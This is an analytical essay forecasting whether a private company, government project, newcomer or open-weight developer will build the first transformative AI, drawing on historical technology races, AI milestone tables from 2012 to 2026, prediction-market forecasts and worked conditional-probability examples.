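| Human genome | Some, from drug companies | At first, but not by 1998 | New machines and methods, then industrial effort | Yes, it already had a project | Declared tie |
| mRNA vaccines | Yes, and governments ordered in advance | No, but public money sped things up | Older idea, then industrial effort | Yes, within weeks | Private partnership with public support |

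One clear state victory in the four races chosen for this table does not mean that states win a quarter of the time. As with Xerox and RCA, people remember these races partly because they were dramatic. Bell Labs' invention of the transistor in 1947 was at least as important as the genome draft, but few people call it a race because it has no famous loser. The statistical record of government-led inventions is a better source of base rates. Almost any theory could also be made to fit these four races if its conditions are chosen after the fact, since four yes-or-no conditions allow sixteen combinations and the races can cover at most four of them.

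Two of the four winners also don't fit a single category. The genome "winner" was both a company and an international consortium that included a charity. BioNTech was new to the vaccine business, Pfizer was an incumbent, and they came from different countries. A forecaster allowed only one answer would have had to choose between BioNTech, which had the technology, and Pfizer, which ran the trial. The same problem could arise with AI if a new laboratory had the crucial idea but used an incumbent's computers to carry it out.

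The reasons for each result are more useful than the count. No private contestant tried to build the atomic bomb because a company could not have paid for it, or sold it to anyone but a government. In the other three races, private contestants could afford to compete, and state support did not guarantee victory. This fits the wider record, in which governments mostly led projects that nobody else would pay for.

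### Where present AI fits

The clearest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that AI already has a large market. Millions of people pay for models that are still well short of transformative AI, whereas a half-finished bomb would have been worth nothing. That income helps fund the next model, much as the Wright brothers' bicycle business paid for their flight experiments. This would change if governments stopped laboratories from selling their strongest models, or if the laboratories chose to keep them in-house.

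So far, private companies can afford to develop AI. A project that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would cost around $225 billion today, less than a third of what Anthropic has committed to spend on future computing power. But those commitments depend on continued growth, so a collapse in revenue or investment could still leave the state as the only possible funder. The genome race moved from public to private as the work got cheaper, and AI could move the other way if the last step cost several trillion dollars.

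It is hard to say whether the decisive step in AI will be an idea or an industrial effort. Training and running frontier models takes enormous data centers, which resembles the industrial effort behind the atomic bomb. But private companies are building these data centers, so an industrial race favors today's incumbents unless a state decides to outspend them or take them over. If the missing piece is an idea, the Wrights' victory and the early work on mRNA suggest that newcomers have a chance. But the centrifuge shows that a better idea may not be enough, because whoever can afford the expensive method may finish before anyone gets the better one to work.

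Governments already know that AI matters, so the United States is past the stage it was at with the atomic bomb when its uranium committee left the British report in a file. But governments may still not know when to act or whom to back. The War Department saw the value of flight in 1898 but chose the wrong machine. Officials could also overlook a private breakthrough, as most of the world overlooked the Wright brothers' flight in 1903.

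Fear of a competitor could make up for some of this ignorance. The belief that Germany was building a bomb drove the Manhattan Project for about two years after Germany had given up the idea. A mistaken belief that China had a secret state project could be enough to start an American one.

If AI gave the US government a similar fright, it would have no frontier laboratory of its own to speed up, whereas Collins in 1998 could redirect laboratories that his project already funded. The Covid vaccines are probably the closer precedent. The government announced Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine program, two months after the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic, and it mostly paid companies to speed up work they were already doing. If officials responded to AI in the same way, they might spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave a private company in charge of the first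 transformative system.

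## Who has been first in AI so far, and by how much

AI's record is shorter than the history of other technologies, but it is more relevant to the question. The table lists twelve thresholds reached since 2012, with the developer that first reached each one in public, the next developer to match it, and the time between them.

| Date | Threshold | First developer | Type | Next developer | Public lead |
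|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | AlexNet labels photographs with far fewer errors than older methods | University of Toronto | University | Clarifai, November 2013 | About 1 year |
| June 2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models | Google | Company | OpenAI's first GPT model, June 2018 | 1 year |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 does many language tasks after seeing a few examples | OpenAI | Company | AI21 Labs, August 2021 | 14 months |
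| March 2023 | GPT-4 does well on many professional exams | OpenAI | Company | Google's Gemini Ultra, February 2024 | 11 months |
| September 2024 | o1-preview reasons at length before it answers | OpenAI | Company | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI | Company | Google DeepMind | 2 days |
| September 8, 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem, with an outside force | OpenAI | Company | Buckmaster and Alpöge, by November 20 | At most 73 days |
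| October 26, 2026 | Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies | None needed | Same day |
| November 20, 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem, without an outside force | Buckmaster (New York University) and Alpöge (Anthropic) | University and company | None known by December 5 | Open |
| November 20, 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic's Alpöge, with Claude | Company | None known by December 5 | Open |
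| November 23, 2026 | Proof that VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic | Company | OpenAI | Under 4 hours |
| December 5, 2026 | Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Anthropic and OpenAI | Companies | None needed | Announced together |

The older dates involve some judgment. AlexNet is the easiest to place, because its error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The transformer is a design rather than a level of ability, so its row shows how long another laboratory took to build an important model on it. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the gap was 8.5 months by Cloutier and colleagues' stricter test.

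At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result first, on July 19, after three former medalists had graded its proofs. Google DeepMind waited until July 21, when it became the first to announce a gold-medal score from the contest's own graders.

### The mathematics and cryptography results of 2026

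Half the table comes from less than three months of 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Howlett reports that a mathematician compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

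On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger solution (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). It needs no outside force. A force of zero also counts as smooth, so their solution settles OpenAI's version too. The table therefore puts OpenAI's public lead at 73 days or less.

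The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released a proof on the same day, made with Anthropic's model Claude and written as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

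The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved it with methods whose running time grows more slowly. The discovery has no practical use yet. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only for puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables.

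VP ≠ VNP is a statement about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except for some plus and minus signs. Computers can calculate the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* grid quickly. VP ≠ VNP implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰⁰.

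Anthropic released its proof of the algebraic version of P ≠ NP on November 23, and OpenAI released its own 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares the two results in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Leaving out constants, Anthropic proved that the number of steps must be at least *n* raised to the power (log *n*)^(1/3), and OpenAI proved the same with (log *n*)^(1/4). Both exponents grow without limit, so both proofs succeed, but Anthropic's result is stronger because its exponent grows faster.

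OpenAI probably did not copy its proof from Anthropic's in those four hours. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. A copy would presumably have matched Anthropic's stronger result.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

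### How often the leader stayed ahead

In six of the eleven steps between consecutive rows of the table, the same developer was first at both thresholds. OpenAI accounts for four consecutive steps, from GPT-3 to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic for the two in November 2026. In three more steps, one of these companies went from leading alone to sharing first place, or the reverse. The lead passed entirely from one developer to another only twice, from Toronto to Google and from Google to OpenAI.

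The type of developer in first place changed less often than the developer itself. A private company was first or joint first at every threshold from 2017 on, so a company stayed in front in ten of the eleven steps. These companies were all American, and since GPT-3 they have kept their models' weights private. No government-led project appears in the table.

How often the same organization comes first at two thresholds in a row depends heavily on which thresholds the table includes. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins in November 2020, would fit between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Adding it would reduce the repeats from six out of eleven to five out of twelve, because the lead would pass from OpenAI to DeepMind and back. The two results of November 20 came from the same mathematician, so they are hardly separate evidence that Anthropic stays ahead. Adding AlphaFold 2 or counting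 those two results as one would barely change how often the same type of organization repeats.

The lead in AI moved quickly from universities to companies. Within half a year of AlexNet's victory, Google bought the small company founded by AlexNet's three creators. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. The models that followed soon cost more than a university could pay.

University researchers can still be first to a result by using a company's model. Aaronson describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song that solves a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect the points of a network. They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was on sale to the public. OpenAI would still count as first in an attribute forecast about who builds a system, but a university might count as first if the forecast were about who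 first does something important with it.

Public leads have become much shorter. Up to GPT-4, the next developer took about a year to catch up. In the five cases since July 2025 where another developer has matched the leader's result, the lead has ranged from zero to 73 days.

Part of this change comes from what the table measures. A company with a finished proof can hold it until a competitor publishes and then release it within hours, but it can't respond that quickly to a new model if it still has to train its own. A published proof also leaves competitors little reason to produce another, so the Riemann hypothesis may never have a "next developer." The gap between the leaders and outsiders has shrunk less than these near-ties suggest, since open-weight models are still months behind. DeepSeek, for example, needed about four months to publish an open-weight model with a gold-medal score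 on the 2025 Olympiad problems.

Mathematics may also suit today's models unusually well, because a computer can check the answers. Williams points out that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding. The 2026 rows are therefore better evidence of who leads in work a computer can check than of who leads in AI research overall.

### First in private and first in public

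All the dates in the table are dates of public disclosure. A developer may reach a threshold days or months before disclosing it, and the delay varies a lot.

| Result | Finished | Announced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a professional Go player | October 2015 | January 2016 | More than 3 months |
| DeepMind's Gopher, a language model comparable to GPT-3 | December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 months |
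| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | By September 23, 2026 | October 6, 2026 | About 13 days |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | October 16, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | 10 days |
| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | November 16, 2026 | November 20, 2026 | 4 days |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | By November 27, 2026 | December 5, 2026 | At least 8 days |

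The Unique Games Conjecture is about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Its starting date comes from the file name of the paper that Aaronson (2026) links to in *Shtetl-Optimized*, and may not be the day of the discovery. The date for the Riemann hypothesis comes from Alpöge's own timeline, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

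Public leads can be misleading when these delays differ between companies. The public lead is the private lead plus the rival's announcement delay minus the leader's. Suppose one company crosses a threshold on March 1 and announces it on June 1, while another crosses it on April 1 and announces it on May 1. The second company appears to be a month ahead, although it was a month behind.

The dates for GPT-3 may be misleading in this way. By public dates, OpenAI was 14 months ahead of AI21 Labs, but DeepMind had finished Gopher about seven months after GPT-3 came out. OpenAI's private lead over DeepMind was therefore about seven months plus however long OpenAI had held GPT-3 back before announcing it. That total is less than 14 months unless the delay was seven months or more. For VP ≠ VNP, the public lead of under four hours is much shorter than any delay in the table, so outsiders can't tell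 which company had its proof first.

One reason companies delay publishing results is to check and clarify them. Before posting its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the work of understanding, checking and publishing it, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). Williams recruited the two researchers who had proposed the hypothesis. One of them called the first version completely unreadable, so the group wrote a clearer one before publishing.

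The company's wider interests can also affect when it announces a result. Alpöge wrote that the timing of the Riemann announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). For safety reasons, the companies told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before they told the public. Eight days before the joint statement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis but couldn't give details on the record.

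A company has a strong reason to announce a proof soon, because another company could take the credit, but a system that speeds up AI research would be more valuable if kept private. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some might never be released. The delay before the public hears about an AIR-10 system could therefore be closer to GPT-4's seven months than to the four days for the Riemann hypothesis.

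Contracts can also affect when a company says it has crossed a threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which independent experts would have to verify a declaration of AGI. It suggests that such a threshold may reward a company for delaying the declaration or being vague about what its system can do.

Secrecy once hid both the name of the first developer in cryptography and what type of organization it was. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secret messages, and the public long credited university researchers in the United States with inventing it in 1976 and 1977. In 1997 the British intelligence agency GCHQ revealed that its own staff had worked out the main ideas between 1970 and 1974. An intelligence agency may likewise have already known about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026,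 and it would have had good reason to stay silent.

### Disputes over credit

Even when the dates are clear, people may disagree about whose achievement a result is. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Buckmaster posted about his progress with Alpöge on closely related problems. Live Science reported in September 2026 that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

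If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI was still the first to publish a solution, but a professor and an employee of a competitor deserve part of the credit for the idea. In an attribute forecast, the first developer's type would then change from a company to a partnership between a company and a university. That is a smaller change than the one in the headlines, which shift the credit from OpenAI to Anthropic.

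*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof on its own, because Alpöge guided it for months. Alpöge agrees that he chose the direction, but he also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof would not meet a threshold that requires an AI to work without human help. A private company gets the credit whether Alpöge or Claude contributed more, because Alpöge works for Anthropic, which developed Claude.

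Anthropic's paper on the proof of VP ≠ VNP names Claude as the only author. Three days earlier, the company had credited another major proof to a person working with its model.

### Why near-ties make the type easier to forecast

When two companies are very close, chance decides which is first. One training run might fail, or a researcher might try the right idea a week earlier. But if both companies are of the same type, that type of organization will be first whichever company wins.

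Suppose two private American companies expect to cross a threshold a week apart, and a third developer, of another type, expects to need six months longer. The errors in these estimates are independent, each with a standard deviation of two months. The slightly faster company has only about a 53% chance of being first, but the chance that one of the two companies is first is over 99%. If less is known about the third developer, so that its date has a standard deviation of six months, the chance that one of the two companies is first falls to about 87%.

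Companies of the same type may also tie more often than chance would suggest, because they use similar methods and learn from each other's results. Voss reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both dated their disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to October 16, and *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) describes the results as independent. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with Anthropic's proof 41 days later, so OpenAI's result may have contributed to Anthropic's most famous success.

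The dates of these results were much harder to predict than the kind of organization behind them. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams, and Metaculus forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 shortly before Alpöge's announcement, according to Mowshowitz. Someone who shared those views could still have predicted that an AI that proved it soon would probably belong to a large private American company. That prediction is easy to make in hindsight, but the long run of private companies in the table would have supported it at the time.

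A near-tie between different types has the opposite effect, as in the race for the human genome. The Riemann hypothesis was nearly another example. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and shown to other mathematicians months earlier. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, and Masullo considers it far from ready. But if he had finished a correct proof in the summer, a forecast that AI would be first would have been wrong, however strong the AI companies were.

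How reliably we can forecast the first developer's type therefore depends on how far the leader is ahead of the nearest contender of another type. In December 2026 that contender is probably Moonshot. Measured by public releases, its best model was 93 days behind the closed models. That is much longer than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, but shorter than the seven months GPT-4 was kept private before its release. If Moonshot came first, its openness and country would be surprising, but it would still be a private developer, as expected.

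## Turning the evidence into probabilities

The published crowd forecasts agree that a private company will probably build the first transformative AI. They are less reliable on finer points, because few people made them and their numbers are often inconsistent. A forecaster can improve on them by splitting the question by date, since the case for each of the four answers depends heavily on how soon transformative AI is built.

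### The published forecasts

The table shows Metaculus users' July 2025 forecasts for the first transformative AI alongside the latest forecasts from the site's separate questions about the first AGI.

| Type of group | First transformative AI | Rescaled to 100% | First AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit company | 76% | 72% | 87% (by October 2026) |
| Government | 15% | 14% | 11% (by October 2026) |
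| Nonprofit | 5% | 5% | 8% (July 2025) |
| Open-source community | 5% | 5% | No question |
| University | 4% | 4% | 4% (late 2024) |
| Other | 1% | 1% | No question |
| Total | 106% | About 100% | 110% |

The forecasts for transformative AI add up to 106% because the page groups six yes-or-no questions whose answers don't have to be consistent. Dividing each forecast by 1.06 brings the total to 100%, but it assumes that forecasters overstated every option in the same proportion. Subtracting the whole excess from the for-profit companies' forecast instead gives them 70% and leaves the government at 15%, which hardly differs from the result of dividing by 1.06.

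The AGI forecasts have changed little. The probability of a for-profit company being first was 90% in July 2025, 89% that October and 87% a year later. The probability for a government project rose from 10% in early 2025 to 11%.

After the same rescaling, for-profit companies get 79% for AGI and 72% for transformative AI. Much of that gap probably comes from the answer options, since "open-source community" and "other" get six percentage points for transformative AI but aren't options in the AGI questions. The different thresholds may explain some of the rest, because a government would have more time to take over development before an AI transformed the economy than before one reached AGI.

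Forecasts on separate questions can also contradict each other. At the end of 2024, 69 Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that a nationalized organization would develop the first AGI. A few weeks later, 90 forecasters gave a 10% chance to a government project of any kind. A nationalized laboratory would presumably count as a government project, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

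Forecasts of which specific developer will be first have changed more. The table compares Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) with *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money.

| | Manifold, April 2025 (51 traders) | Manifold, November 2025 (about 60) | Metaculus, 2025 (61 forecasters) | Metaculus, June 2026 (78) |
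|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 20% | 24% | 34.6% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 29% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic | 16% | 12% | 18.2% | 26.4% |
| These three together | 67% | 65% | 74% | 81% |

On Metaculus, Anthropic overtook OpenAI between the two readings. On Manifold, Anthropic lost a quarter of its share during 2025, not long before its models reached the top of the rankings. Manifold traders' estimate for private companies of any kind was much steadier, at 90% in April and 91% in November. They gave a government a 9% chance both times.

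Manifold's rules affect these numbers. If nobody has revealed human-level AGI by 2030, the market resolves to whoever has made the most progress, so the prices partly reflect who traders expect to be ahead at the end of 2029. The rules also credit government-funded work to a company if the company does most of it. A government-led project carried out by a single private contractor, which the workshop participants thought the second most likely form of such a project, would therefore usually count as a win for the company.

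Different markets can also have different favorites. The Information reported that two other Manifold markets favored Google DeepMind. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that in December 2025 traders expected Google to win the 2026 AI race. Whether they were right depends on the measure, since in late November 2026 Google led the user votes on Arena but not Artificial Analysis's index.

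### How far to trust the forecasters

About 1,900 people have forecast the date of AGI on Metaculus, but only 97 have forecast whether a government project will build it. That question gained seven forecasters between early 2025 and October 2026, a period in which the White House set up classified testing of frontier models and a task force on superintelligence. In June 2026, a question on whether the state would nationalize any of several AI companies before 2030 had three forecasters. With so few forecasters, one person changing their mind can move the overall forecast, and a forecast that stays the same may do so because nobody has revisited the question.

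Forecasters have little reason to update their forecasts, because the questions close far in the future and, for now, nobody gains or loses anything by leaving an old forecast in place. The question on transformative AI closes in 2100, the one on named developers in 2075, and the one on a government project in 2039, though that one is scheduled to resolve in 2099. The arrival of AGI may settle some of them much sooner.

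Betting for money doesn't guarantee good judgment either. The Deep View warned that many traders on the large markets are members of the public with no special information. In December 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance that someone would buy Anthropic by the end of 2026 at 36%. A year later, Anthropic is instead a public company worth well over a trillion dollars.

None of these questions has been resolved yet, so the best available check is how similar groups of forecasters did on AI questions that have been. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic,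 and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
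| The largest AI company has $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd was judging his own forecasts along with everyone else's, but most of these misses are too large for that to matter. There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecaster expected the best model to score 88% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but it scored 81%. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

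Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, but they have been roughly right about how little it has changed the economy so far. So Todd's results are a good reason to expect AIR-10 earlier than the crowds do, but a much weaker reason to expect an economic transformation earlier.

They provide almost no direct evidence about who will be first. Company leaders came closest in predicting speed, but they benefit if people believe that a private company, especially their own, will win. Policy experts may know more about what a government would do, but nobody has scored their forecasts on this kind of question. In the government workshop, they considered a government-led project more likely than the forecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives no reason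 to prefer either group, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on that tournament's short-run questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public.

AI forecasters could soon make up for the shortage of human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had won by about 20 points. But Alexander (2026) lists conditional forecasts in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* among the things AI hasn't yet shown it can do well, such as estimating the chance of a stock market crash *if* a particular party wins an election. Splitting an attribute forecast by date requires conditional forecasts.

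### A forecast split by date

The threshold in this example is AIR-10, and a project in any country counts as government-led only if it meets the strict rule. All the percentages are illustrative. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

| When someone crosses the threshold | Chance | Chance that a government-led project is first, in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
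| By the end of 2028 | 60% | 5% | 3 points |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| Later | 15% | 35% | 5.25 points |
| Total | 100% | | About 13% |

The 5% is low because two years is a short time for a government to start a project and reach transformative AI first, though it could still do so by quickly signing a contract with a leading laboratory. By the 2030s a government would have had time to react, so the last figure is close to the workshop's 34%.

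The probabilities of the other three answers need to be estimated the same way, and the four probabilities must add up to 100% in each period. Here an open-weight developer means a private company that publishes the weights of its best models today, whether or not it would publish those of a transformative model.

| When | Today's three leaders | Another private company | Open-weight developer | Government-led project |
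|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2029–2032 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Later | 25% | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| Weighted total | 67% | 12% | 8% | 13% |

The dates have a large effect on the totals. The next table keeps the chances within each period and changes only the timing.

| Chance of each period (by 2028, 2029–2032, later) | Today's three leaders | Another private company | Open-weight developer | Government-led project |
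|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 15%, 10% | 74% | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 67% | 12% | 8% | 13% |
| 33%, 27%, 40% | 52% | 17% | 10% | 21% |
| 20%, 25%, 55% | 43% | 20% | 12% | 25% |

The third row roughly follows the Metaculus forecast for AGI. In October 2026 its median was November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The median had been February 2033 in June, more than two years later, so anyone who takes their dates from this forecast should expect their attribute forecast to move as well. If the median keeps getting earlier, as Todd describes, probability shifts from the government to the leaders.

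Timing alone can't explain the gap between 13% and the workshop's 34%. With these conditional chances, a forecaster would have to be almost certain that nobody crosses the threshold before 2033 to reach 34%. Someone who believes the workshop's figure must think a government could act much faster than the table assumes. The 5% deserves the most scrutiny because it applies to the most likely period. Raising it to 15% would add six points to the total, slightly more than doubling the last period's 35% would.

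The forecast will also change if nobody reaches AIR-10 by the end of 2028. The first period then drops out, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The chance of a government-led project doubles from 13% to about 26%, and the leaders' chance falls from 67% to 41%, even if no government has acted. A forecaster who still gives 13% in January 2029 has implicitly changed at least one of the estimates behind that figure.

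### Attributes that go together

A joint table gives each combination of country and openness its own probability. Multiplying the separate probabilities would be right only if openness had nothing to do with country, and in 2026 the leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese. If there is a 12% chance that the first developer is Chinese and a 4% chance that it publishes the system's weights within six months, multiplying would wrongly treat the two as independent and give about a 0.5% chance of both. These numbers are also illustrative.

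| | Closed | Open weights within six months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 84% | 1% | 85% |
| Chinese | 9% | 3% | 12% |
| Elsewhere | 3% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Total | 96% | 4% | 100% |

The table puts the chance that the first system is both Chinese and open at 3%, six times the result of multiplying the two separate probabilities. For an American open system, multiplying overstates the chance, giving 3.4% (0.85 × 0.04) compared with 1% in the table.

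Multiplying correctly requires a conditional probability. A quarter of the Chinese cases in the table are open, so the chance that the first developer is Chinese and its weights are open is 0.12 × 0.25 = 3%. The conditional probability also applies to news. Someone who learned only that the first developer was Chinese should raise the chance of open weights from 4% to 25%.

Government leadership is also correlated with the other attributes. A state that took charge of AI for national security reasons would be very unlikely to publish the weights, so nearly all the government-led cases count as closed. A forecaster who wants the probability of a private, American and closed winner has to estimate how many of the 13 percentage points for government-led projects are American. If it is ten, the answer is 84 − 10 = 74%.

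### Signs that should move the forecast

How far news should move a forecast depends on how much more likely the news is if a given answer is true than if it is false. Suppose a new laboratory gets a model into the top five on two independent indices, and this is three times as likely if a new laboratory will be first as if one won't. If the earlier forecast gave a new laboratory a 12% chance, the odds were 12 to 88. Multiplying by three gives 36 to 88, which is 29%. The other answers shrink in proportion to keep the total at 100%, so the three leaders fall from 67% to 54%.

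The table applies the same method to other signs, starting from the totals in the worked example. The multipliers are rough guesses, and their order is more reliable than their size.

| Sign | Answer it bears on | Multiplier | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find research at two or more leaders going four times its old pace, with no such change at outsiders | Today's leaders | 2 | 67% to 80% |
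| The leaders' public lead over the best outsider grows from three months to more than six, on private tests too | Today's leaders | 1.5 | 67% to 75% |
| Officials get control over training at a leading laboratory and a right to the finished model | Government-led | 8 | 13% to 54% |
| Congress funds an AGI program worth tens of billions of dollars, without that control | Government-led | 2.5 | 13% to 27% |
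| A law requires a license to release a frontier model | Government-led | 1.2 | 13% to 15% |
| A new laboratory has a top-five model on two indices | Another private company | 3 | 12% to 29% |
| An open-weight developer is first to a major new ability | Open-weight developer | 4 | 8% to 26% |
| DeepSeek trains a model close to the frontier on Huawei chips | Open-weight developer | 2 | 8% to 15% |
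| Moonshot loses access to advanced Nvidia chips and its next model slips | Open-weight developer | 0.5 | 8% to 4% |

Even official control over a leader's training raises the government's odds of being first only to about even, because a competing company could still get there sooner. Metaculus forecasters seem to think similarly. As of October 2026, the median answer to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was February 2028, well before the median date for AGI. Yet forecasters on the site give a government project only an 11% chance of building the first AGI. They may expect such a project to lose, or they may credit its success to the companies doing the work. It's also possible that the 91 people who answered one question disagree with the 97 who answered the other.

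Signs that share a cause shouldn't be counted separately. If Moonshot released a remarkable model, the company would probably rise on several indices, but the rankings after the first would add little evidence. A forecaster can better account for a long stall in progress by moving probability to the later periods. If the frontier rose by only six points on Epoch AI's index over the next year, instead of the recent 14, a forecaster might move from the 60% row of the timing table to the 33% row. That change alone would raise the probability that another private company gets there first from 12% to 17%, without a multiplier.

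Some widely reported news should hardly change the forecast, such as Anthropic and OpenAI swapping places in a ranking or a start-up's latest funding round.

The most informative signs may also come late. In October 2025, the median forecast among 65 forecasters on the site was that historians would conclude the first AGI had been running for 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, before the public knew of it.

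## Which governance decisions depend on the answer

A rule written for a large private company may do nothing about a secret government laboratory, a start-up without customers or a model that anyone can download. Lawmakers can try to cover every kind of developer, but most policies in use or under discussion in December 2026 reach only some of them.

### Which policies reach which developer

| Policy | Today's leading laboratories | Private newcomer | Open-weight developer | Government-led project |
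|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Only if they signed | Only if it signs | Only if it signs | No |
| White House testing framework | Yes, but voluntary | Only with a state-of-the-art closed model | Reportedly not | No |
| Main duties of California's SB 53 | Yes | Only with revenue above $500 million | Same test, and hard to enforce abroad | No |
| US controls on chip exports | No | Mainly if Chinese | Mainly if Chinese | Mainly if Chinese |
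| Bill to limit the Pentagon's uses of AI | Only if the Pentagon uses their models | Only if the Pentagon uses its model | Only if the Pentagon uses its model | Yes, if the Pentagon runs it |

Established companies are the easiest to reach, partly because they have customers, investors and a reputation to lose. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the six companies that signed September's voluntary White House accord promised internal controls, board oversight and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

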